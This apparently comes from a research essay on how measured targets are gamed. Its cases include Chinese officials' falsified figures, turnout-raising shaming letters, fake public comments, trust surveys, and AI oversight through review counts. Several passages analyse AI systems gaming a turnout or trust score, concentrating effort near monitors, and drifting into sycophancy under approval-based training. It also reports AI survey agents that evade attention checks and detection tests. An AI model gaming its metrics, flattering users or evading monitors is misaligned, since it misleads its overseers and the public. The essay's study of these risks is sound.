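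Henan province dropped its target altogether. It had ranked local governments by how much investment they attracted from other provinces, and in January the authorities reported that some had inflated the figures. Wu (2026) reports in *河南：纠治数据虚报问题 树牢求真务实政绩观* that the province immediately stopped collecting, assessing and ranking this figure. That removes the reason to falsify it, but the province no longer has a figure for how much outside investment it attracts. Wu's evidence that officials now do more useful work includes figures for one district of Zhengzhou, which had made more than 700 visits to firms and solved more than 150 of their problems. Districts could easily inflate these figures too if they were ranked by them.

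Both accounts come from the state news agency and rely heavily on local officials, so they show what the two places changed but are weak evidence that the changes worked. Elsewhere the old methods continued. The November notice from Xinhua, published over three months after the study campaign was due to end, describes two counties under the city of Cangzhou, in Hebei province. Suning County had a target for attracting investment from other provinces, much like the one Henan had abolished. Just before assessments, it had local firms bring in shareholders from outside the province. One shareholder had paid in only 1,000 yuan for a 0.02 per cent stake. The county claimed 17 projects this way between 2025 and August 2026.

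Suning was gaming its target, since the shareholders existed and had invested, if only barely. Qing County falsified the figures for its online sales target. Officials told firms to exaggerate their sales and made up bank records to support the claims. Inspectors checked five firms and found false figures at four. According to the notice, Cangzhou had assessed its counties on these targets without checking the results. The authorities had made the same complaint about Nanjing in April.

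### From officials to AI systems

An AI system that has to raise a number, and has some influence over how people record it, faces the same choice as the leaders in Nian's model. The main difference is how much effort falsification takes. Nian points out that leaders who invent growth have to win over potential dissenters and make the components of GDP fit together. AI could make both much easier. In Qing County, officials had to produce false bank records and get firms to cooperate, and any of the people involved could have refused or informed on them. A system that can write a consistent set of accounts in seconds needs help from fewer people.

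In the earlier example, inspectors with an even chance of catching invented growth reduced it to half the level of real growth. Suppose AI lets an official invent the same amount of growth with a quarter of the effort, and nothing else changes. The official's best choice is then 5 points of real growth and 10 of invented growth. Real growth returns to its level before there were inspectors, while reported growth rises to 15 per cent. Inspectors would have to catch the invention seven times out of eight to bring it back down to half of real growth.

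Punishment is also less likely to deter an AI system. The survey teams appear to have worked because leaders worried about their careers, and an AI system has no career to lose. Developers can lower its score whenever they catch it cheating, but training adds up the results of many attempts. If inspectors catch a trick one time in ten, the other nine successes will reinforce it unless the penalty is large enough to outweigh them. A county leader has only one career and may avoid even a small risk of dismissal. Nian found that the most ambitious leaders responded least, which suggests that deterrence weakens as the reward grows. It may therefore work poorly on systems whose only reward is the score.

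Officials also falsify figures more slowly than software could. Suning's leaders looked for token shareholders when an assessment was due, while an AI agent could adjust a figure all year. Nanjing's agencies took 18 days to confirm that a single company's trade was suspect. That pace may be adequate when officials have to arrange each false figure by hand, but it would not be if software were creating hundreds of plausible trading companies a week.

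In other respects an AI system should be easier to supervise than a county leader. Its operators can log everything it does, whereas officials in Fujian passed figures around in envelopes. They can test copies of it on cases where they already know the true answer. They can also deny it access to the records that determine its score, much as automation stopped local officials from handling air-quality data. The system could still concentrate its efforts near the monitors, as those officials then did.

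All of these safeguards depend on operators wanting to know the truth. Suppose the city council with the turnout target has announced its nine-point rise in a press release and must then decide whether to pay for an inquiry into how the system achieved it. The council would be in much the same position as Zhangzhou, because a thorough inquiry might discredit the result it had announced.

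## Field evidence on voter turnout and public comments as targets

Turnout figures and comment totals only count actions. People tend to treat high turnout as a sign that citizens care about public affairs and that the winners have broad support, and officials treat a large number of public comments as a sign of how strongly people feel about a proposed rule. The figures can stop reflecting these things in at least three ways. The mix of participants may change, so that a larger electorate resembles the population less. Taking part may come to mean something different, for example if people vote mainly to avoid embarrassment. And some participants may not be real, or may not know that someone has used their names.

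Experiments can provide some evidence of why people voted, which an audit of the ballots can't. American public records show who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can contact a random selection of people and then look up whether they voted.

### Letters that named the neighbours

In a standard model, a person votes if pB + D > C, where p is the probability that one vote decides the election, B is what the person would gain if the better candidate won, D is the satisfaction of voting, and C is the time and trouble voting takes. Because p is tiny, the decision depends mostly on D and C. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, divided D into the satisfaction of doing one's duty and a social part, which grows with the chance that other people will find out whether the person voted.

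They tested the social part before Michigan's primary in August 2006. They randomly assigned 180,002 households to get either no letter or one of four, all of which urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

| Letter | What it added to the appeal to civic duty | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.7% |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% |
| Hawthorne | A notice that researchers would check public records to see who voted | 32.2% |
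| Self | The household's own voting record, with a promise to send an update after the election | 34.5% |
| Neighbors | The neighbours' voting records as well, with the same promise | 37.8% |

The Neighbors letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the council's AI system did in the opening example. The letter cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for door-to-door canvassing and $35 or more for phone banks.

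The letter contained nothing about the candidates. The plain appeal to duty raised turnout by 1.8 points, so the other 6.3 points came from telling people that others were watching. Those extra votes are weaker evidence that residents care about politics than votes cast without a letter.

This doesn't show that the letters did any harm, because Gerber and colleagues measured only turnout. The letters may even have done some good. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports that households that got the Neighbors letter were still more likely to vote that November and in two primaries in 2008, though not in the 2008 presidential election. They may have got into the habit of voting, which most people would welcome, or they may have gone on worrying about the neighbours. Many recipients phoned to demand that the senders take them off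 the mailing list.

Gerber and colleagues did not advocate shaming, but they thought its low cost would make it "an inevitable development in political campaign craft". They also suggested that American turnout fell sharply after the 1880s partly because the secret ballot and other changes made it harder to watch voters. If so, reforms that made voting freer caused some of that fall, and anyone who judged the reforms by turnout would have considered them a failure.

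Some governments have put similar pressure into law. Italy used to post non-voters' names outside the town hall and stamp "Did not vote" on their certificates of good conduct, which could make it harder to find work or childcare. Australia fines people who don't vote, and about nine in ten enrolled voters take part in its federal elections. Because the ballot is secret, the fine can't make people who turn up choose a candidate. About one in twenty ballots for Australia's lower house is blank or invalid. That share is only a rough guide to how many people turn up just to avoid the fine, because it includes mistakes on a complicated form and misses people who number the candidates at random.

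Compulsory voting has one large advantage, though, because if everyone votes, the voters are the same people as the population. After a campaign that raises turnout by a few points, the voters may still differ from the population.

### Who the extra voters are

*Get out the vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) describes a study the two did with Lynn Vavreck. They reanalysed 24 experiments covering 1.2 million voters, and used public records to estimate how likely each person was to vote without any contact. On average, door knocks, letters and phone calls raised turnout more among people who were already likely to vote, although one might expect the opposite because regular voters would have voted anyway. Enos and Fowler think one reason is that likely voters are more likely to answer the door or the phone, and more likely to respond if they do.

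An earlier version, in Fowler's doctoral dissertation, covers 26 interventions that had raised turnout. Eighteen of them widened the gap between likely and unlikely voters, nine by a statistically significant amount, while only two significantly narrowed it. The gap matters because likely and unlikely voters differ in their circumstances and political views. People one standard deviation more likely to vote had family incomes about $6,000 higher, were more likely to be strong partisans, and were less likely to support raising the minimum wage.

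The Neighbors letter was among those that widened the gap. By the dissertation's estimates, it raised turnout by 11.2 points among people two standard deviations above the average likelihood of voting, and by 4.8 points among people two standard deviations below it. Gerber and colleagues had found that the letters affected frequent and infrequent voters about equally. The two findings are compatible because Gerber and colleagues used a logistic scale, on which a rise from 10 to 14 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 59.

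Whether the electorate became less representative also depends on the measure. The dissertation's figures imply that, without a letter, about 56 per cent of the likely voters and 4 per cent of the unlikely ones would have voted. The letter widened that gap from 52 points to about 58, but it more than doubled turnout among the unlikely voters and raised it by only a fifth among the likely ones. If the two groups were the same size, the unlikely voters' share of votes would have risen from about 7 to 12 per cent. These estimates are rough at the extremes, but they show that an electorate can become more representative while the turnout gap grows.

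The experiment also left out the people whom campaigns find hardest to reach. Gerber and colleagues removed everyone who didn't vote in the 2004 presidential election, because many of those names belonged to people who had moved or died. They chose recipients at random within their sample. A campaign seeking the most votes for its money would instead pick the people most likely to respond, which can change the electorate much more.

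### Buying the cheapest votes

Suppose the council's AI system has $100,000 to spend, and an extra vote costs $20 in group A and $60 in group B. If the system's only goal is turnout, it will spend everything on group A and add 5,000 votes. Splitting the money evenly would add 2,500 votes from A and about 833 from B, for a total of about 3,333, which is a third worse by the council's own measure.

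Suppose also that each group has 50,000 eligible residents, and that 30,000 people in A and 15,000 in B would vote without a campaign.

| How the system spends $100,000 | Extra votes | Turnout | B's share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 0 | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Everything on A | 5,000 | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Half on each group | 3,333 | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| $40,000 on A and $60,000 on B | 3,000 | 48.0% | 33.3% |
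| Everything on B | 1,667 | 46.7% | 35.7% |

Group B makes up half of the population but initially only a third of the voters, and the plan with the highest turnout reduces that share further. Keeping B's share at a third means giving up 2,000 of the 5,000 votes. This can happen even if the system isn't designed to disfavour B, and it may not have any data on the groups, as long as it can predict which residents are easy to persuade.

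The threefold difference in cost is invented, but a smaller difference would lead to the same plan. The Neighbors letter costs the same to send to anyone, so the dissertation's estimates imply that each extra vote cost more than twice as much to gain from unlikely voters as from likely voters.

In practice, each extra vote from group A should eventually cost more as the system runs out of people who are easy to persuade. The system would then turn to group B, but that may take a while. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the states they targeted most heavily. They found no evidence of diminishing returns to traditional ground campaigning, even though each side had contacted voters about 200 million times.

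### AI outreach to voters

Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, tested an early kind of automated outreach. Resistbot, a political chatbot, reminded its users to vote in a 2019 election and told them where and when they could. This raised their turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 had found smaller increases. Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann a small fee, but had no right to review the paper. A bigger limitation is that people who use a political chatbot are already interested in politics, so the result may not apply to anyone else.

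Most research on newer chatbots has not measured votes. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used the guide, a chatbot that drew on nonpartisan sources, said they were more likely to vote. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred, according to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. Intentions are a weak substitute for votes, partly because people routinely exaggerate how often they have voted.

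The guide's results beyond turnout are more encouraging. Its users chose candidates who were closer to their own views on policy, and they felt less hostile towards the other party's supporters. If these effects hold up, a voter guide could improve elections even without affecting turnout, and a council that judged it by turnout alone would miss the benefit. In another experiment, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot called BallotBot with the digital version of California's official voter guide. As well as asking about voting intentions, they tested what people had learned about ballot propositions and how much they later remembered.

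Many campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used AI to text voters without waiting for evidence about its effect on votes. In most cases a human wrote the first message and the AI took over if the voter replied, according to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. One vendor, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 by July. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News, for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to help voters feel that someone was listening.

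The vendors' figures describe conversations. A partner at another firm, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He said some people had talked to its chatbot for hours. Long conversations are easy to count and help sell the service, but they are another proxy, and the people who have them might have voted anyway. One voter in Ohio, who sometimes got five political texts a day, complained that she had no idea who was sending them.

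Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate used the AI bot Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won easily, but there was no comparison group to show whether the texts contributed to the win.

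A low reply rate limits what even a very persuasive chatbot can do. Suppose chatting with the AI had made each of those 10,000 people 8.1 percentage points more likely to vote, the same effect as the Neighbors letter. That would have added about 800 votes. Sending the letter to all 1.1 million voters would add about 89,000, if it worked as well as it did in Michigan. It probably wouldn't work that well in a busier election, but the difference is so large that an AI system rewarded for turnout, and free to choose its methods, would have good reason to send letters that shame people into voting rather than chat with them.

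When people do stay to talk, AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured political attitudes and donations, but not votes. In one experiment, participants chatted with either an AI model or a professional canvasser from a British fundraising firm, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group.

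Donating real money is closer to voting than answering a survey is, although donating pennies from a bonus takes less effort than going to a polling station. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the conversations typically lasted about 10 minutes. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, but even a short-lived effect could matter if the conversation took place the day before an election.

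Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at why AI was more persuasive on political issues. Its advantage over elite debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human, so the most likely explanation is that it can fit far more factual claims into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at telling them apart. Rewarding a system only for getting people to vote would therefore do little to favour true claims over false ones.

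None of these field studies rewarded an AI system for raising turnout, although some laboratory experiments have rewarded AI systems for winning votes. The field studies show that the methods exist and roughly how well they work. The models in an earlier section suggest which methods a system would choose.

### Public comments and people who never wrote them

Inventing public commenters is much easier than inventing voters. Election officials check voters against a register, which makes inventing them difficult and risky. American agencies usually invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and many accept comments without checking who sent them. Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count the comments, but a lopsided count can be hard to ignore.

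In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million, using real people's names without their consent. A college student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million more under invented names.

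Neither side needed AI to produce fake comments, and the fakes were repetitive enough for researchers to filter out. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, set aside the form letters and near-duplicates, leaving about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves. Of these, 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal. People who write their own comments are not a random sample of the public, so this result could not replace an opinion poll, but it was more informative than the raw count, which had become almost meaningless. The method works only if mass-produced messages look alike, and a language model can easily word each one differently.

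In June 2025, Southern California's air regulator voted on a plan to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters by setting sales targets for electric ones and charging fees on gas ones. The regulator's staff expected the plan to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Agency insiders said a typical agenda item attracts only a handful of comments, but this one drew tens of thousands of emails. More than 20,000 of the emails opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

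The emails had made the agency's staff suspicious, so its cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency rightly said this was too few to draw a conclusion. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the supposed senders, the true share who knew nothing about their messages could have been anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. People surprised to learn of a message sent in their name may also have been more likely to reply. With answers from 200 randomly chosen senders, the agency could have estimated the share to within about seven percentage points.

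CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Its chief executive had earlier told a trade publication that the messages came from real people, after "aggressive omni-channel outreach" to more than half a million residents. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. Nobody outside the campaign knows exactly how it used AI. If it sent messages without people's knowledge, it was falsifying the count. If residents read a draft and agreed to send it, the software only made it easier to take part, although 20,000 such emails would still be weaker evidence of strong feeling than 20,000 letters people wrote themselves.

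It's also hard to say how much the emails affected the vote. Insiders thought they almost certainly had an influence, but Klink, who took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article, had a commercial reason to make it sound powerful. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many objected to the cost. An opinion poll might have given the board a better idea of what residents wanted, although AI can now answer surveys as well.

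Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air*, written by a supporter of the plan who watched the meeting, reports that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said that some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Some constituents may well have been that angry, but Rodriguez could not easily tell which of the emails came from them.

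## Surveys: measured trust and warranted trust

A survey avoids one weakness of a comment count, because the pollster can choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to write in. Governments use surveys to follow public trust in institutions, which official records don't contain. Trust figures are harder to interpret than turnout, because more trust isn't obviously better. People who trust a dishonest tax office would be better off trusting it less. *Warranted trust* is trust that rises and falls with how trustworthy an institution is, and a trust survey measures how much people trust the institution but not how trustworthy it is.

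### How the OECD measures trust

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asks people how much they trust their national government on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports the latest results from 33 member countries, most of them surveyed in autumn 2025. On average, 40 per cent of people answered 6 or above, which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust. Another 43 per cent answered 4 or below, and 15 per cent chose 5. In the 18 countries with data from all three survey rounds, the share with high or moderately high trust fell from 43.2 per cent in 2021 to 40.8 in 2023, then rose to 42.7 in 2025.

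This headline figure would be easy to game. It counts only people who answer 6 or above, so a campaign could concentrate on those who answer 5. Moving a third of them up by one point would raise the figure by five percentage points, about twice the fall between 2021 and 2023. The average answer would rise by only 0.05 points.

Trust also depends heavily on whether people feel they have a say in what the government does. Those who do are 47 percentage points more likely to trust it than those who don't, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). Only 31 per cent think that people like them have a say. Some of the others are presumably right that they lack influence, which would make their distrust reasonable. A government might raise the trust figure either by giving them more influence or by persuading them that they already have it.

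The OECD argues that trust in a democracy should fluctuate, because this gives institutions a reason to improve, so it doesn't treat every fall in trust as a problem. A government that could count on 80 per cent trust whatever it did would have less reason to govern well.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should be for people to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than simply to trust more. For O'Neill, trustworthiness consists of competence, honesty and reliability, and it depends on the task, so she might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. She also doubted that polls showed how much people really trusted institutions, since many who told pollsters they distrusted an institution still relied on it.

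The political scientist Pippa Norris applies a similar distinction to whole populations in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022). A sceptical public trusts institutions that perform well and distrusts those that don't. A credulous public trusts institutions that don't deserve it, while a cynical one distrusts institutions that do. Norris argues that people judge more accurately in open societies, where they can get independent information about how institutions perform.

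Suppose a city has four agencies that advise residents individually. The trust an agency deserves is the share of its advice that is right, and the trust it receives is the share of residents who follow its advice. The city runs a campaign that raises the trust every agency receives to 0.8.

| Agency | Trust it deserves | Trust before the campaign | Trust after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
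| Health | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Housing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pensions | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Before the campaign, residents' trust in each agency is slightly too high or too low, but they rank the four correctly. Afterwards, average trust is much higher, and residents can no longer use it to judge which agencies are good. If each agency advises 1,000 residents, the campaign leads people to follow 1,000 more pieces of advice in total, of which 360 are right and 640 are wrong. Most of the harm comes from the pensions office, where 500 more people follow advice that is usually wrong.

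The city could instead have helped residents to trust each agency exactly as much as it deserved. Trust in water and health would have risen by 0.1, and trust in housing and pensions would have fallen by 0.1. The average would have stayed at 0.55, so an AI system rewarded for raising it would have gained nothing from the best possible outcome. The average would also be 0.55 if residents ranked the agencies backwards, trusting the pensions office most.

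### Answers people give when they are afraid

Surveys in China routinely find that over 90 per cent of people support the government, but some of them may be afraid to say otherwise. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* (Carter, Carter and Schick) tests this with *list experiments*, which let people express an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.55, about 65 per cent must agree with the sensitive one.

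Over 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly, but support in the list experiments was between 50 and 70 per cent. Carter and colleagues regard even these lower figures as an upper bound on real support, presumably because some people may still have been afraid.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because list experiments can also make support look too low. If a fifth of respondents carelessly answered "two" whatever was on their list, true support of 90 per cent would be measured as 72 per cent. A typical list experiment with 2,000 respondents also has a margin of error of about eight points, compared with about two for a direct question.

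Other studies have found much smaller gaps. Wenfang Tang used a list experiment in a face-to-face national survey in China in 2012–13 and found only about four percentage points more distrust of the central government than direct questions did. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues used the same method and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at roughly 80 per cent, against 87 per cent when they asked directly.

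*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) compares how often people skip survey questions about their government. In many authoritarian countries, people skip them no more often than people in democracies do, which suggests that the questions may not be very sensitive there. Skipping is more common, however, in countries without competitive elections for the top office. This measure would also miss frightened people who hide their opinions by giving the approved answer.

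Fear probably inflates trust figures in some authoritarian countries, including China, but nobody knows by how much. A government could therefore raise its score by frightening people more. Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang found a sign of this in China, where people's answers to sensitive and less sensitive questions about the regime diverged after a local political purge. Trust figures can also rise for other reasons. Chinese people reported more trust in local officials after inspectors got those officials to report growth more honestly.

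### Accurate persuasion and partisan swings

Measured trust can also rise because people have learned something true. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested whether AI could protect people's confidence in elections from false rumours (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, 2026). They randomly assigned 5,432 registered voters to get either factual material about a set of rumours or neutral material about other election topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the material, which came as an article or, more often, through a chatbot. Everyone then read two published articles that made false or unsupported claims, for instance that dead people were still on the voter rolls.

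The factual material reduced belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and about 0.2 points of this reduction remained after the election. It also raised confidence in an accurate national count by 0.16 points. This looks like warranted trust, because the material was accurate and there is little evidence of significant fraud in recent American elections. Another reason is that the rumours were about the national count, and confidence did not rise significantly for people's own ballots. Material that simply made people feel good about elections would probably have raised both.

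But the experiment doesn't show that the method produces trust only where it is deserved. Linegar and colleagues didn't include a badly run election for comparison, and a chatbot might have raised confidence just as effectively there. Their result would be stronger evidence of warranted trust if the method had also lowered people's confidence in election offices with serious problems.

After the election, the effect on confidence shrank to 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Before the election, Democrats had rated their confidence in the national count at about 8.4 and Republicans at 5.8. Once Donald Trump had won, Republicans' confidence rose by about a point relative to other voters', which was about six times the effect of the accurate information. A party's victory is very weak evidence of whether officials counted the votes correctly, so this swing is hard to justify as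 a judgement of their work. If an election agency's staff had earned bonuses for public confidence, those bonuses would have depended mostly on who won.

### When approval becomes a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added, among other changes, a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

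Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Three days after the release, it began to reverse the update. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

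A public agency could easily make the same mistake, although trust in an institution is different from approval of a chatbot. Suppose a benefits office trains its chatbot on whether claimants say they trust the office after a conversation. Claimants with hopeless appeals would probably give higher ratings if the chatbot told them their chances were good, and the office would collect those ratings weeks before the claimants lost.

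### AI systems that answer surveys

These problems arise even if every respondent is a real person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes online surveys by itself. The agent has an invented age, education, income and so on, remembers its earlier answers, and types at a human pace with occasional typos. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also avoided tasks that would have given it away, such as reciting the American Constitution.

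One added instruction could control the agent's opinions. Its invented respondents normally approved of President Trump 34 per cent of the time. Approval rose to 98.3 per cent when Westwood told the agent to favour the Republicans, and fell to zero when he told it to favour the Democrats. The invented respondents still reported the party loyalties he had assigned them, so the manipulation would be hard to spot. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls just before the 2024 election. They would have cost about five cents each to run, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

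Shifting the result of a trust survey would take a few more fake respondents. In a survey of 2,000 people with 40 per cent trust, replacing 100 real respondents with agents that always express trust would raise the figure to 43 per cent. That three-point rise is larger than the change in the OECD's average between rounds. Most of the OECD's national surveys use online samples that fill quotas for different groups. These samples are more exposed to fake respondents than samples drawn at random from a list of addresses.

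Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is the easy part, because an agent would also need accounts on a survey platform, with a believable history, and would have to get past checks for coordinated activity. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable. A Prolific-funded study found likely AI text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*, Westwood said that outsiders couldn't verify this because Prolific had not let them use its detection tool.

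The best evidence so far is more recent. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to see which ones people fail. They kept the five that worked best, including measures of typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text, which an AI agent reads but a person can't see. Only 2.4 per cent of the 211 failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

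The tests caught every agent that worked alone and had no information about the tests, including versions based on Westwood's instructions. They never caught an agent whose designer built it with full knowledge of the tests. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring because that agent cost $6.23 per survey and each survey paid $1, so nobody could make money with it. But someone who wants a better trust score doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, the 100 fake respondents in the example above would cost $623, plus whatever it took to get them onto the platform.

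Surveys with an open link don't even have that barrier. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey for which the researchers expected about 60 answers and had received 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the new answers.

### Repairs that lose real people

Some older fixes for bad survey data work against careless humans but probably not against AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans who had signed up to take polls online. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who fell for a trap question like this cut the share who said "yes" to nearly everything from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Westwood's agent never fell for such questions.

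Pew also tried checking respondents' identities against voter records, which made the data worse. About half refused to give their name and address, and those who refused were less likely to be bogus than those who agreed. Of the respondents Pew could match, 12 per cent said "yes" to nearly everything.

Identity checks are a particular problem for measuring trust, because people who distrust institutions may be the least willing to identify themselves. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, 2026) expect stricter checks, such as face or eye scans, to drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a register. If those people trust the government less than average, a survey that excludes them will overestimate trust. Recruiting a random sample offline avoids much of this trade-off between blocking bogus respondents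 and deterring real ones. Mercer considers such panels generally immune to bogus respondents, though they cost more and have other problems.

### The case for raising trust directly

Low trust can prevent good institutions from working. A health agency with a safe vaccine can't protect people who refuse it, and a sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect it to. The OECD notes that governments with more public trust find it easier to carry out reforms without heavy enforcement. Distrust can also reinforce itself, since an agency that everyone ignores will achieve little and so look incompetent.

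People may take years to notice improvements. In Greece, trust in the government fell to 7 per cent in 2012, during the economic crisis. Unemployment has since dropped to 8.5 per cent, the budget is in surplus and new pensions arrive much faster, yet trust fell again between 2023 and 2025. The OECD suggests that public opinion is lagging behind the reforms. If so, the Greek government has good reason to tell people about them.

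Greece also shows the risk of judging institutions by how much people trust them. Trust exceeded 50 per cent in 2004, when Athens hosted the Olympics. That year, the European Union's statistics office reported that Greece had been understating its budget deficits.

The case for raising trust is therefore strong when separate evidence shows that an institution is sound. In the four-agency example, the campaign did some good by leading people to follow 200 more pieces of the health agency's advice, of which 140 were right. The city would have done better to promote that agency alone, but it would have had to check the advice to know which agency to choose. The method of raising trust also matters, because people who are given evidence they can assess can change their minds if the agency gets worse.

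### What a measure of warranted trust would need

A measure of warranted trust needs evidence about the institution as well as about public opinion. The OECD describes its survey as a complement to performance indicators. For example, independent auditors might re-examine a random sample of a tax office's decisions and find that 92 per cent were correct. Researchers could then ask people how likely they think the office is to decide their own case correctly. This question is narrower than asking whether they trust the office, but the answers are on the same scale as the audit result. If people expected 70 per cent, they would be too distrustful.

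A single comparison could match by luck, as the averages did in the four-agency example, so researchers would need to compare several offices over several years. They would mainly check whether trust changes when performance does. They could also randomly assign people to see accurate audit results from either good or bad offices. Confidence should rise among those who see the good results and fall among those who see the bad ones. If it rises in both groups, people are probably responding to the publicity rather than to the evidence.

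The audit would have to cover honesty as well as accuracy, and honesty is harder to measure. Researchers would also have to decide how much each should count, a problem that democracy scores share. And the right level of trust can differ from person to person. An immigration office might decide 95 per cent of cases correctly but only 60 per cent of those that depend on documents from a particular country. Applicants from that country would be right to trust it less than other people do, and a campaign that raised their trust to the same level without fixing the decisions would leave them worse informed.

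## Counts of human review as a measure of human oversight

When software makes decisions about people, the easiest way to track human control is to count how many of those decisions a person has reviewed. Most systems already record who approved what, and a review count is simple to write into a rule. It is also the counterpart of AI's share of decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking. Review matters for control because nobody can stop a bad decision that they never see. But control also requires that the reviewer would notice a wrong decision and could change it, and a recorded approval is weak evidence of either.

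### Where law and companies rely on human review

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. Article 14, in the text on the European Commission's website, requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations), override or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 14 comes into force in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

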